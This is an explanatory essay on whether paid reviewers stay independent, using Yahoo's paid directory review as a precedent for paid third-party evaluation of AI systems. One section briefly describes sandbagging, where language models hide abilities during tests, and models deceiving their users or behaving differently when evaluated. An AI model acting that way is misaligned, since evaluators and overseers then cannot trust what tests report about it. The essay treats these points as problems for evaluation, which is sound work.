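# Yahoo's paid directory review as a precedent for paid evaluation of AI systems

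## What web directories did and what AI evaluators do

A web directory is a list of websites that human editors sort into categories. Yahoo, which two Stanford University graduate students started in 1994, ran the most popular one. From 1999 it charged site owners for a fast review by its editors, but told them that the fee did not buy a listing. Outside organisations now test AI systems for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Some charge the companies they assess, and some refuse to. Both cases raise the question of whether reviewers can take money from those they review and still judge them freely.

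### How Yahoo's editors worked before the fee

In a web directory, people visit websites, summarise them in a line or two and file them under headings, as Search Engine Land's *The Yahoo Directory* (2014) explains. Yahoo had 14 main headings, from Arts and Humanities to Society and Culture, with layers of narrower ones beneath. A crawling search engine collects pages automatically and matches them against the words a user types.

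According to Yahoo's *Form 10-K* (1998), its annual report to the American securities regulator, site developers submitted "substantially all" of the directory's listings, and employees called surfers reviewed and categorised them. To submit a site, its owner went to the category that seemed right, clicked a link at the bottom of the page, and entered a title and a short description. A surfer then looked at the site and accepted or rejected it. The surfer could also move the site to another category or rewrite its title and description. Editors put a special symbol beside sites that they thought stood out within their subject. Software later checked the links and removed dead sites.

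In February 1999 the owner of a site called Webmistress@Work went through these steps without paying and described them in ClickZ's *Divine Secrets Of A Yahoo! Listing*. The owner had wanted a listing under "women in business". Yahoo warned in its instructions that its staff would always make the final decision on placement, but that a well-chosen category would speed up the process. So the owner chose a narrower category, for women and the internet, and the site was accepted 15 days later. The owner thought this was because an overworked editor had only to click "OK". One successful application is weak evidence about how Yahoo handled the rest, but the account shows that Yahoo asked applicants to do much of the sorting themselves.

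The rest of the sorting took judgement. KQED's *The Way We Were* (2014), by a former member of the directory's staff, describes long arguments over whether to label a group of sites "pro-life" or "anti-abortion", and whether to file a country under Burma or Myanmar. Many of the surfers had come from bookshops and libraries. These are fond memories from people with some reason to think well of their old job, but the editor in charge, Srinija Srinivasan, raised the same difficulty at the time. Search Engine Land describes her as Yahoo's fifth employee and the web's chief gatekeeper. She gave a talk on the directory at Stanford, and one question in the abstract, published in Stanford University's *Untangling the Web*, is how far a directory can stay neutral "when the mere act of classification is inherently editorial".

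### Why a listing mattered and why the queue grew

A business wanted to be in the directory because its customers were looking there. InternetNews' *Yahoo! Responsible for Half of Search Referrals* (1999) reported that in March 1999 the traffic-measurement firm WebSideStory found that Yahoo sent 45.92% of all visitors who reached websites from search services, while Excite, its nearest rival, sent 21.68%. The sample included more than 50,000 sites, but Yahoo's share covers everything on Yahoo that led people to other sites, not just the directory.

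Yahoo searched its own listings first and showed results from an outside search engine only if the directory had nothing relevant, so a site that Yahoo's editors, called surfers, had not accepted could appear only as a fallback. Even a listed site depended on the editor's wording, because Yahoo searched the few words of each listing and not the site's pages. An editor who dropped one word from a description could make a site "effectively invisible" to people searching for that word, as Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered search engines, recalls in MarTech's *As Jerry Yang Steps Down, Remembering The Yahoo Priority Queue*. Some people wondered whether the government ought to regulate Yahoo. Christian du Lac, a former surfer, told KQED that people begged him to list their sites because they thought their company's survival depended on it.

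Submissions came in faster than the editors could read them. At the end of 1996, Yahoo had 44 surfers among 155 employees and more than 500,000 listings, according to its *Form 10-K* (1997). A year later it had 80 surfers and more than 750,000 listings. For a team that averaged some 60 people, the net gain of about 250,000 listings meant roughly 16 per surfer per working day. The surfers also had to deal with rejected sites, repeat submissions and the upkeep of old entries. By December 1998, the directory had passed 1.2 million listings, according to Yahoo's *Form 10-K* (1999). Much of the growth was commercial. Harvard University's *Yahoo Category Size Over Time* lists 177,970 entries under Business and Economy in 1997 and 452,610 in 1999.

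Yahoo nearly doubled its number of surfers in 1997, while its listings grew by half. But the company warned investors two years running that it had at times suffered "significant delays" in processing submissions. Steve Berlin, the first surfer it hired full time, told KQED that more sites were missed than got in, and that no number of extra staff would have solved the problem. *Getting listed in Yahoo*, a guide for site owners that was online in November 2000, put the usual wait at six to eight weeks for a good site that followed the rules. It advised owners to try again after two months if they had heard nothing. Yahoo did not explain refusals to owners who used the free route. They had to guess what was wrong, and some presumably resubmitted sites that were still unsuitable.

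Yahoo's earliest remedy for the delays was a free "priority queue". Jerry Yang, one of the founders, offered it on 10 November 1995 to a mailing list of internet marketers who had been complaining about the wait, in a message that MarTech reproduces. Anyone who added a password to the email field of the submission form would get a review within seven days, up to five entries a week for each organisation. Yang asked for good submissions in return, and for links back to Yahoo where appropriate. He reserved the right to turn a site down and kept "full editorial control" over where links went. Yahoo was therefore offering faster reviews, without guaranteeing acceptance, more than three years before it charged for them. It introduced a $199 fee in 1999, as InternetNews' *Yahoo! Offers to Speed Reviews for Fee* reported.

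### What a third-party evaluator does

The third-party evaluator is the AI counterpart of the surfer. It is an organisation outside the developer (the company that builds an AI system), and it tests the system or checks the developer's claims about its safety. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) gives METR and Apollo Research as examples. Government institutes and academics do similar work.

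Much of AI evaluators' work consists of testing for dangerous abilities. Somebody first has to work out how a system could contribute to a disaster, and then turn that scenario into a question that a test can answer. The evaluators collect problems or build tasks, and decide how to score them. They also have to draw out the system's best performance with careful prompts, extra software or further training, which the field calls elicitation. To test whether a language model would help a novice in biology engineer a harmful pathogen, for example, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that evaluators might gather questions from specialists, try different prompting strategies and attempt to get round the model's safeguards. If evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, the system will look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

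Behavioural tests examine what a system does with its abilities, such as whether it pursues a goal its user never set or deceives the people it works for. These tests are harder to trust because a system may behave differently when tested. Researchers have prompted and trained language models to hide particular abilities during an evaluation, which is called sandbagging. Thurnherr and colleagues add that deception is difficult to assess without examining the model's inner workings, which outsiders can do only if the developer gives them access.

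Evaluators also check a developer's claims about itself, such as that it has certain safeguards in place or follows a published safety policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most ambitious version of this work. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. That information could include the model's internals, training records, governance documents and interviews with staff. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

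This is a proposal, and several of its authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products.

AI evaluations have a more varied audience than web directories did. Brundage and colleagues name AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers. Under their proposal, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. A bad result could lead a board to delay a release or an insurer to refuse cover. It could also lose the developer a government customer if purchasing rules required audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to adopt such rules, with especially strict requirements for health and defence.

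### The parts of the comparison

Brundage and colleagues cite three precedents: financial auditors, security specialists whom companies hire to break into their networks, and laboratories that test consumer products. A web directory is a more modest precedent, but its parts correspond fairly closely to those of an AI evaluation.

| Part | Yahoo's directory | Evaluation of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
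| Applicant | Owner of a website | Developer of the system |
| Reviewer | Yahoo's surfers | Third-party evaluator |
| Payer | Advertisers; from 1999 also site owners who wanted a fast review | The developer in some cases; in others a government, a foundation or another donor |
| Reader | People looking for websites | Boards, regulators, customers, investors, insurers |
| Verdict | Acceptance or rejection, with a category, title and description | Findings about abilities, behaviour or the truth of the developer's claims |

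The comparison is weakest in the top row, because a developer does not always apply. An evaluator can test a publicly sold product without asking anyone, much as a surfer could look at any site on the open web.

### Four freedoms of a reviewer

Editorial independence is a reviewer's freedom to decide what to examine, what to conclude and what to publish, without pressure from those who pay or those under review. It also includes being able to stay in business after a harsh verdict. A reviewer can have some of these four freedoms without the others.

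Yahoo's surfers were free in principle to examine any website, and they could normally see all of it without permission. In practice, site owners determined what the surfers reviewed, because the surfers spent their days on the owners' submissions. An AI evaluator can choose freely among public products but needs the developer to grant access to an unreleased system or a company's internal records. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the scope and timing of assessments that use non-public information.

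Yahoo told applicants that it made the final decision on where to put a site, and its editors overruled applicants' wording often enough to annoy them. It also had a commercial reason to guard its reputation for independence. In its report for 1997, Yahoo listed independence among the main factors on which services like its own competed. An AI evaluator's conclusions leave more room for quiet pressure than a yes or a no. For instance, a finding that a system "could assist" an attacker can become "showed limited ability to assist" without anyone lying.

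Yahoo could publish whatever it liked in its directory, but it listed only the sites it accepted. A user who failed to find a site could not tell whether the editors had rejected it, had not yet reviewed it or had never heard of it. Readers of AI evaluations can face a similar problem for a different reason, since developers often have a say in what gets published. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from the public record whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

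Before 1999 no site owner paid Yahoo for a review. The company survived on advertising, which it sold to about 2,600 customers in 1997. Some of those customers surely had websites they wanted listed, but no single rejection could have hurt Yahoo much. An evaluator that depends on fees from developers is in a weaker position, because only a handful of companies build the most capable systems. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an organisation which needs steady business from the companies it evaluates has an incentive to produce favourable assessments to stay on good terms with them, though they do not cite a case in which this happened. Even if a contract guarantees an evaluator the right to choose its tests, reach its own conclusions and publish, the developer can hire somebody else next time.

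## How Yahoo's paid review worked and changed, 1999 to 2014

Yahoo launched its paid review service, Business Express, on 10 February 1999 as part of a package for small companies that wanted to sell online, according to InternetNews' *Yahoo! Expands Small Business Services* (1999). Yahoo's editors reviewed a paying site sooner than they otherwise would have, and the site's owner owed the $199 fee whatever they decided. Within three years Yahoo had made payment compulsory for new business listings, raised the price by half and started charging it every year.

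### From an optional fee to an annual one

The main commercial categories in the table are "Business to Business" and "Shopping and Services", both under Business and Economy. By November 2000, sites with adult content paid a higher price, $600.

| From | Main commercial categories | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| February 1999 | Free, or $199 once for a faster review | Free |
| Before November 2000 | Free, or $199 once | Free, or $199 once |
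| November 2000 | $199 once, compulsory | Free, or $199 once |
| During 2001 | $299 once, compulsory | Free, or $299 once |
| 28 December 2001 | $299 a year, compulsory | Free, or $299 once |

At first only sites that sold products could use the service. Srinivasan, the directory's editor-in-chief, told InternetNews that it was meant for people whose livelihood depended on their internet business. She said that part of the fee would pay for extra reviewers to handle these submissions, and that Yahoo would handle other requests as quickly as before. Sullivan, the journalist who covered search engines, recalled in ClickZ's *The Impact of Yahoo!'s Annual Listing Fee* that site owners had lobbied Yahoo to introduce a fee because free submissions took so long.

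Yahoo later opened the service to sites in every category, although only companies in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand could buy it, according to the November 2000 edition of *Getting listed in Yahoo*. Owners of any kind of site could still wait for a free review.

Businesses lost that choice the same month. CDitty's *how'd they do that?* (2000), a message to a mailing list for web developers, quotes a warning dated 19 November that all commercial sites now had to pay to enter the two main commercial categories. ONLINE's *Internet Search Engine Update* (2001) reported the same change in January. Dyer's *When did this start?* (2001), from the same mailing list, quotes Yahoo's explanation that it had extended the paid programme to "build a useful, comprehensive web directory" and to meet the needs of people who submitted sites.

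This was a weak reason to make the fee compulsory. A fee keeps some businesses out, so it makes a directory more comprehensive only if it pays for more reviews than it deters. The optional fee had helped owners in a hurry, but owners willing to wait gained nothing when Yahoo removed the free option. Yahoo probably also wanted the money. ONLINE described several search companies looking for new income at the time, including AltaVista, which had agreed to carry paid results, and Inktomi, which had begun charging owners by the page to index their sites.

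Site owners could avoid the fee by submitting to free parts of Yahoo. Carroll (2001), in *Yahoo "commercial" sites*, suggested that owners short of money try the directory's regional categories, which were still free and had relatively few entries. Yahoo's editions for countries such as Britain and Australia also still accepted free business submissions, according to *How to submit to Yahoo*, a mid-2002 guide for site owners.

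Yahoo raised the price to $299 during 2001. ClickZ's *Yahoo! Ups the Ante* reported that Yahoo was following LookSmart, a rival directory, and said the fee was still well worth paying because a good position in Yahoo could bring more visitors than all other search engines combined. By October, Yahoo had shortened the service's name to Yahoo Express.

Yahoo charged the fee again each year for sites submitted to the commercial categories on or after 28 December 2001, and dropped the listing if the owner stopped paying. Sites submitted earlier stayed listed without an annual fee. Sullivan thought Yahoo had almost certainly exempted them for legal reasons, since it had essentially sold them the listing fee as a one-time charge. One shop could therefore pay $299 a year while a competitor in the same category paid no annual fee, because their owners had applied a few days apart.

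In return for the repeated payment, Yahoo let owners request changes to a listing when they renewed. Changing a listing was otherwise so difficult that ClickZ had called it "a Herculean task". The editors also examined each site again on the anniversary of its acceptance, according to *How to submit to Yahoo*. Yahoo told Sullivan that it would email owners before each renewal so that they could cancel.

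### What the fee bought

Yahoo promised paying applicants an answer, but some expected a listing. In March 2001 Ryan Finley, president of the online survey company SurveyMonkey, told the web developers' mailing list that Yahoo had charged the company's card but had not yet listed its site or replied. He expected a refund if the site was not listed by the next day, when the promised seven business days ran out. Dyer replied that Yahoo had promised only to review the site, and had chosen its words on purpose.

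Yahoo did not refund the fee if it rejected a site, but it told the owner why and allowed one free appeal within 30 days. According to the early 2002 edition of *Getting listed in Yahoo*, an owner who lost the appeal had to pay again for another attempt, and Yahoo ignored second appeals.

*How to submit to Yahoo* lists the usual reasons for rejection, some of them technical faults and others matters of taste. An editor could reject a site because it had broken links or "under construction" signs, or because it failed to display properly in the browsers of the late 1990s. A business also had to give a physical address, preferably not a post office box, to guard against fraud. Editors had much more discretion in judging whether a site had enough original content. Yahoo's explanations to rejected owners were often so general that the owners had to work out the details for themselves.

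Yahoo's editors had the same control over paying sites as over free ones. In October 2001, Yahoo told Express applicants that its editors would decide where to place each site. The editors could also rewrite a site's description, which mattered because most visitors searched the directory instead of browsing it.

The fee did not buy a higher position either. Yahoo listed most sites within a category alphabetically by title. New listings spent a week near the top with a "New!" label before moving to their alphabetical place, and some popular sites appeared under a separate heading. Editors marked outstanding sites with a small pair of sunglasses and kept them permanently above the alphabetical list. Yahoo awarded the sunglasses only in noncommercial categories, so no business could get them in the categories where payment was compulsory.

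Submission to noncommercial categories also stayed free, though people disagreed about who qualified. Sullivan wrote that even a commercial site could submit noncommercial content to a suitable category for free, and that Yahoo did accept such submissions. *How to submit to Yahoo* warned that any commercial site would have to pay, whatever category it belonged in. The same guide described a large grey area, where much depended on which editor looked at the site and in what mood. An editor would probably forgive a baseball site one banner advertisement on each page, but might treat several as a sign that the owner was running the site to make money.

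Site owners who submitted for free still lacked most of the other protections, including an explanation of any refusal and a guarantee that someone would look at their site. On WebmasterWorld (2004), an online forum for site owners, a Yahoo representative confirmed that non-profit organisations could pay a one-time fee for a review within seven days. A member who had been trying the free route replied that free submissions to noncommercial categories had never worked, however good the sites were.

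A paying owner got a guaranteed review, a quick answer, an explanation and a chance to appeal. Each of these could raise the odds of acceptance even if the editors applied the same standard to everyone. For example, an owner who learned that a site had failed because of two broken links could fix them and appeal.

### Waiting times and verdicts

Srinivasan's promise that free submissions would not slow down is hard to check. Waits were already long before the fee. In August 1997, complaints from site owners led Sullivan to start a survey of how long Yahoo took, announced in Search Engine Watch's *The Search Engine Report* (1997). That autumn he expected submissions to keep taking several weeks or longer, and he added in Search Engine Watch's *The Search Engine Update, Oct. 6, 1997* (1997) that Yahoo left out some sites because its staff had no time to review them.

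Estimates of the wait for a free listing after Yahoo introduced its fee vary widely. In early 2002 *Getting listed in Yahoo* still gave its earlier estimate of six to eight weeks. Search Engine Watch's *Directory Submission Chart*, whose Yahoo figures date from February 2002, put the wait at two weeks for free submissions and seven days for paid ones. A few months later *How to submit to Yahoo* told site owners to expect several attempts over several months. Some of the difference arises because the chart gave the time in which a successful submission should appear, while the guide described the whole process of getting listed, including failed attempts.

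All of this was advice to site owners, which is not good enough evidence to show whether the free queue grew or shrank. Even if the queue clearly shrank after 2000, that would not prove that the fee had paid for faster work, because Yahoo had by then taken most business sites out of it.

Nobody has publicly measured whether payment made Yahoo's editors more lenient, because there are no public acceptance rates for paid and free submissions, or for the years before and after the fee. The nearest thing to a figure is Sullivan's remark in early 2002 that Yahoo accepted "the vast majority of sites" submitted through the paid service, for which he gave no number or source.

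The acceptance rate could be high even if the editors weren't lenient with customers. Owners were risking $299, so they had good reason to read the rules and fix their sites before applying, or not to apply if their sites had no chance. The rate would also look higher if Sullivan counted sites that were accepted on appeal.

The best period for comparing paid and free submissions would have been February 1999 to November 2000, when businesses in the same categories could either pay or wait. Guides for site owners from the end of that period say free submissions were less likely to succeed. But the owners who paid may have had better sites, and they certainly got more help. To isolate the effect of payment, Yahoo would have had to give its editors a mixture of paid and free submissions without telling them which were which. Srinivasan instead planned to use the fee to fund reviewers for the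 paid submissions. Those reviewers would know that the owner of every site they reviewed had paid, and that these fees helped fund their jobs.

### Sullivan's objection to the annual fee

Sullivan had accepted the one-time fee as a relatively cheap answer to a real problem, but he wrote in ClickZ that the annual fee made commercial listings "far more like advertising than editorial in nature", and he compared them with entries in the yellow pages. Until then, a business that Yahoo's editors approved had stayed in the directory, but now Yahoo would drop it if the owner didn't pay again.

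Andrew Braccia, Yahoo's director of business development, told Sullivan that a recurring fee did resemble the yellow pages in some respects. But he said that every yellow pages entry was an advertisement, and that the yellow pages did not have "the same editorial review process". Yahoo's editors could still reject a paying site, and they still decided how to describe it and where to put it.

Braccia and Sullivan were both right, but about different decisions. Braccia was talking about how a site got into the directory, where the editors' judgement still counted, while Sullivan was talking about how it stayed there. A site could now lose its place for a reason unrelated to its quality, and visitors to the directory would not know why it had gone.

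Sullivan did not expect searchers to notice much. He thought any substantial business could afford $299 a year, and that Yahoo was extremely unlikely to drop a company as well known as Amazon for refusing to pay. The second prediction is awkward for Yahoo because it implies that its editors would keep famous companies that refused to pay, while smaller ones had to pay or leave. He worried most that some niche businesses would find Yahoo too expensive, which could leave gaps in the directory, but he noted that Google's results, which Yahoo used as a fallback at the time, would probably fill them.

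### How renewals changed the value of an acceptance

The annual fee also gave Yahoo a financial reason to accept sites. With a one-time fee, it earned $299 per application whether it accepted or rejected the site. It might have earned slightly more from rejections, since an owner whose appeal failed had to pay another fee to try again.

Annual renewals reversed this. If 80% of accepted sites renewed each year, for example, then of every 100 sites Yahoo accepted, 100 would pay in the first year, 80 in the second, 64 in the third and so on. The average number of payments per accepted site would be 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. Yahoo would therefore earn an average of 5 × $299 = $1,495 from each site it accepted, before discounting later payments, but still only $299 from each site it rejected.

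The renewal rate makes a large difference. The rates below are invented to show the pattern.

| Share of sites that renew each year | Average income from an acceptance | Income from a rejection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $299 | $299 | $0 |
| 50% | $598 | $299 | $299 |
| 80% | $1,495 | $299 | $1,196 |
| 90% | $2,990 | $299 | $2,691 |

The first payment was still a review fee. The later ones were a form of contingent payment, which depends on what the reviewer finds, because only accepted sites could renew. Yahoo could keep every safeguard in its terms and still have more to gain from accepting a site than from rejecting it.

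These figures are for income, not profit. Yahoo had to review renewed sites and run the billing, which would narrow the gap. It also had a reputation to protect, and a directory full of poor sites would eventually have lost its readers. But one doubtful listing among hundreds of thousands does little visible damage, and its renewal income is easy to count.

The calculation also applies to the company, but editors made the decisions. An editor on a fixed salary gains nothing when a site renews, unless managers reward leniency or set targets for acceptances. It is not publicly known whether Yahoo's managers did either, so the calculation is a reason to worry about the annual fee but not evidence that the fee corrupted anyone's judgement.

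### The Commercial Alert complaint and the FTC's answer

On 16 July 2001 Commercial Alert, a campaign group founded by the consumer activist Ralph Nader, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate seven companies for misleading searchers by hiding advertisements in search results. It named AltaVista, AOL Time Warner, Direct Hit, iWon, LookSmart, Microsoft and Terra Lycos, but not Yahoo.

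Commercial Alert's complaint covered paid placement and paid inclusion. In paid placement, a site's owner pays for a higher or more prominent position in a list of results. In paid inclusion, the owner pays to get the site into a search index or directory, or to have it reviewed sooner, without buying a higher rank. Commercial Alert argued that both were advertising, and that searchers who did not know about the payments would think relevance alone had determined the results.

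The companies disputed this. Microsoft's search manager said the company had always disclosed how its "Featured Sites" worked, and AltaVista reported that its users liked its text advertisements. Chris Sherman, who worked with Sullivan at the trade publication Search Engine Watch, was scathing about the complaint in Information Today's *Consumer Watchdog Files Complaint Against Eight Search Engines for 'Crass Commercialism'* (2001). He agreed that clearer labels might be a good idea, but pointed out that several of the accused companies were losing a great deal of money, and thought a few paid links were a minor drawback if they kept the companies in business. He compared the links to the large and bold entries in a telephone directory, which nobody labels as advertisements.

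A site whose owner had paid for a review looked the same in Yahoo's alphabetical list as one listed for free. This makes the telephone directory a weaker comparison for Yahoo's fee than for paid placement, where the comparison is fair because directory readers can see that somebody has bought a bigger entry.

FTC staff replied on 27 June 2002 in *Complaint Requesting Investigation of Various Internet Search Engine Companies* (2002). They decided not to recommend formal action, but said this was not a ruling on whether the companies had broken the law. They also sent letters with guidance to other large search companies, including Yahoo. Sullivan reported in ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 3* that the FTC was not accusing these companies of wrongdoing in the letters. An FTC lawyer told him that the agency wanted services with large audiences to know about its recommendations.

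The staff defined paid inclusion broadly, as any programme that put a site into the pool of possible results when, without payment, it might have been left out or might not have got in "at a particular point in time". Their examples included companies that pay "to have their Web sites or URLs reviewed more quickly". Yahoo's optional fee of 1999 fits this definition, and its compulsory fee does so even more clearly.

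The staff reasoned that search engines had traditionally ranked results by relevance, so people could reasonably assume that they still did. A company that stopped doing so without telling them might mislead them. The staff applied the principle that consumers should be able to tell advertising from editorial content, which the FTC had already used against television advertisements made to look like independent programmes.

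They were more tolerant of paid inclusion than of paid placement. They thought paid inclusion could help consumers by bringing more sites into the index, provided payment did not distort the ranking, and that a search company might even want to advertise that its ranking was unaffected. In their view, disclosure mattered more if paid and unpaid sites appeared together in a way that could confuse people. If every site in a guide had paid to be there, they considered the guide essentially an advertising medium and thought its owner should say so.

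By 2002, Yahoo's commercial categories fell somewhere between these cases. The fee did not affect alphabetical order, and many older sites had paid nothing, but every new business in those categories had to pay. A shop might now also be missing because its owner had decided against spending $299, and searchers could not see whether that was the reason.

The FTC staff wanted companies to mark paid rankings clearly, explain how paid inclusion worked and what effect it had, and avoid statements that might mislead people about how results were chosen. They found that none of the named companies that used paid inclusion explained it adequately. Labels such as "Reviewed Web Sites" were not enough, because searchers could not tell from them that money might have been involved. The staff did not require a particular method of disclosure, and the FTC's lawyers told Sullivan that a company need not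 mark each paid site or list it separately.

The staff cited a survey for Consumers Union, an American consumer organisation, as evidence of what searchers wanted. Interviewers questioned 1,500 US internet users between 20 December 2001 and 7 January 2002. Sixty per cent had not heard that some search engines took fees to list certain sites more prominently. When asked about disclosure of these fees, 44% said it was very important and another 36% somewhat important. Yet 56% said disclosure would not affect which search engine they used, while 30% said it would make them less likely to use one that took fees and 10% said more likely. The staff also mentioned a survey for the BBC in which 71% of British users were unaware that advertisers could pay for prominence.

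These survey questions were all about paid placement, so the results don't show whether people minded a fee for a faster review, or would have trusted a listing less if they had known about the fee. They do suggest that disclosure alone is a weak check, since most people wanted to know about payments but did not expect to act on the information. Sullivan added the example of Microsoft's MSN Search, which had once put an explanatory link beside its featured sites and removed it because so few people clicked.

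Disclosing that a site's owner had paid for a review also could not show whether the fee had influenced the editors. To judge that, readers would have needed to know how often paying sites failed the review, and the FTC's staff did not ask for that information.

### Paid positions, link value and closure

Yahoo sold prominence in the directory as a separate product. In the early 2000s it introduced Sponsor Listings, which put businesses in a box above the normal list of sites in the two main commercial categories. Those categories then held about 634,000 listings in total. According to ClickZ's *Yahoo! Launches Paid Listings Service*, most customers would pay between $25 and $300 a month, depending on the category's popularity. Yahoo's editors had to accept a site before it could appear in the box. If there were too many sponsors to fit, Yahoo rotated them equally so that a richer company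 could not outbid the others for the top place.

Defending the change, Srinivasan told ClickZ that "the most useful commercial directory includes commercial information". She too used the yellow pages as her model, and thought that paid positions helped businesses stand out. The box visibly separated these paid positions from the editors' alphabetical list, while the review fee brought no such separation. In November 2001 Yahoo also began showing paid links from Overture, an advertising company, on its search results pages. Yahoo (2001) promised to keep them in "clearly demarcated sections".

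By then fewer people needed the directory, because Google searched whole pages instead of short descriptions. In 2002 Yahoo made Google's automated results its main search listings, and the directory became "pretty much an afterthought", as Sullivan put it in Search Engine Land.

Site owners kept paying, partly because a listing in Yahoo's directory could raise their ranking on Google. Google ranked pages in part by the links pointing to them, and gave more weight to links from important pages, such as those in Yahoo's directory. *How to submit to Yahoo* was already recommending a listing for this purpose in 2002. In *Worth $299 Per Year to Join Yahoo Directory?*, Baker, an adviser on search rankings, still called the directory one of the most authoritative places to be listed, though he reported that site owners were divided over whether the link was worth the money.

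Site owners had once paid to reach people who browsed or searched the directory, but many now paid for the link itself. Other companies' search engines were thought to treat the link as a sign of quality because Yahoo's editors had approved the site. Yahoo therefore still had some reason to reject bad sites, even though the directory had few readers left to complain about them.

Yahoo seems to have become less strict about collecting the fee. In March 2009, Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo Directory Renewals Going Completely Free?* reported that a few site owners had stopped receiving bills but were still in the directory. One had paid about three years earlier and not since. Nobody established whether Yahoo had decided to keep good sites or its billing had failed. If it was a decision, Yahoo had moved back towards the arrangement Sullivan had preferred, in which an approved site stayed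 listed.

In September 2014 Yahoo announced that it would close the directory on 31 December. Computerworld's *yahoo will ring new year by killing its website directory* (2014) reported that the company offered little explanation beyond "our business has evolved". Engadget's *Yahoo's old web directory still exists, but not for long* (2014) said that Engadget's staff had not realised the directory was still running. Sullivan blamed the directory's decline on Google's better search results, not on the fee.

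## The case for charging for the review and not the verdict

Yahoo's original fee paid for editors' time and did not guarantee a result. Some third-party evaluators charge AI developers on the same principle. The case for this is that skilled review costs money, that the companies that benefit should pay for it, and that reviewers are free to reach any verdict if they are paid regardless of the result.

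### Why developers should pay

Evaluators and developers compete to hire people who understand how the newest AI systems work. METR's founder, Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to judge developers' safety arguments, which are growing more complex and depend on details of training. It therefore hires people who might otherwise work for developers. METR has not taken payment from the leading developers for its evaluations, so others bear the cost of hiring these people.

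The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a similar shortage in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. It reports that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few experts combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of the subject. Repeating a developer's own tests in full also takes a lot of time and computing power.

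A developer can use a credible outside finding to reassure its customers, its board or a regulator. If a charity pays for the work, its donors are covering a business expense for a rich company. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that sometimes tests models before release, charges for-profit developers market rates where practical "to avoid subsidizing private actors" and offers discounts to non-profits and public bodies, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. The public also benefits from evaluations, so it doesn't follow that developers should pay the whole cost. But money that donors spend on these evaluations can't go to work that no company would buy.

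Too small a budget can also bias the result, because it leaves less money for elicitation. A well-funded evaluator may be more likely to find a hazard than an unpaid one. If the developer owes the fee regardless of the verdict, reporting the hazard doesn't change what the evaluator earns from that contract.

### Apollo Research's rules and Yahoo's

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, defends charging for its work. It generally asks clients to pay "a fair market value". It presents this as a temporary arrangement until the field reaches "an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising".

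A fair price matters because a developer could use an inflated fee to reward an evaluator it liked. Yahoo dealt with this by publishing one price for every applicant except owners of adult sites. Apollo's standard is harder for outsiders to check. Few organisations sell these evaluations and few companies buy them, and Brundage and colleagues found that the evaluators typically work under confidential contracts written for each job.

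Apollo also refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome. Yahoo kept its review fee even when it rejected a site, although it could collect its later annual fee only from sites it accepted.

Apollo takes payment for evaluations but does not accept "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Because the rule covers future clients, a developer cannot give Apollo a large gift shortly before its first contract. Yahoo had no such separation. It sold advertising to businesses that might also want a listing, and its Sponsor Listings went only to sites that its editors had accepted.

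However, Apollo's published rule covers grants and investments but not sales. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, because it expected to struggle to meet demand as a non-profit. It is also developing software to monitor AI agents, which it intends to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using them. Apollo could sell that software to a developer whose models it evaluates without breaking the rule.

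*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns about this kind of side business. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Apollo has put its product work in a separate arm. It has also reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first.

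Developers' money can also reach Apollo indirectly. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the supporters of the AI Safety Fund, along with several philanthropies. Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's grant list includes a grant to Apollo for research on monitoring AI agents. This connection is weaker than a grant from a single developer, because no one company can take credit for the money or threaten to withdraw it.

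Apollo also bars anyone considered to have a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. This matters because evaluators may recruit from developers, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of AI companies often cannot sell their shares straight away. No similar rule for Yahoo's editors is publicly known. Apollo's rule works for shares because only some staff own them, but it cannot deal with the hope of another contract, which everyone at Apollo has reason to hold.

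Apollo also turns down work that would lead to its research being misrepresented. Yahoo's closest safeguard was that its editors could rewrite a site's title and description. Yahoo could enforce this easily because it published the directory itself, whereas a developer can summarise an evaluator's findings in its own announcements.

### Other evaluators that charge

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI systems could contribute to biological threats, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses in every public report whether the company paid, never accepts contingent funding, and gives developers no financial control over its work. An evaluator that only recovers its costs has less to gain from another contract than one that makes a profit, but its costs include salaries, so its staff may still need the work.

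Jeff Kaufman, who heads SecureBio's disease detection division, explains in *Thoughts on Taking OpenAI Foundation Funding* that the company under evaluation typically pays for the evaluation. OpenAI paid for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5.

According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), SecureBio also licenses its tests to several developers and has supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers used to design several leading models. If SecureBio later evaluates one of those models, it will partly be judging its own work, and a policy on fees does not address that.

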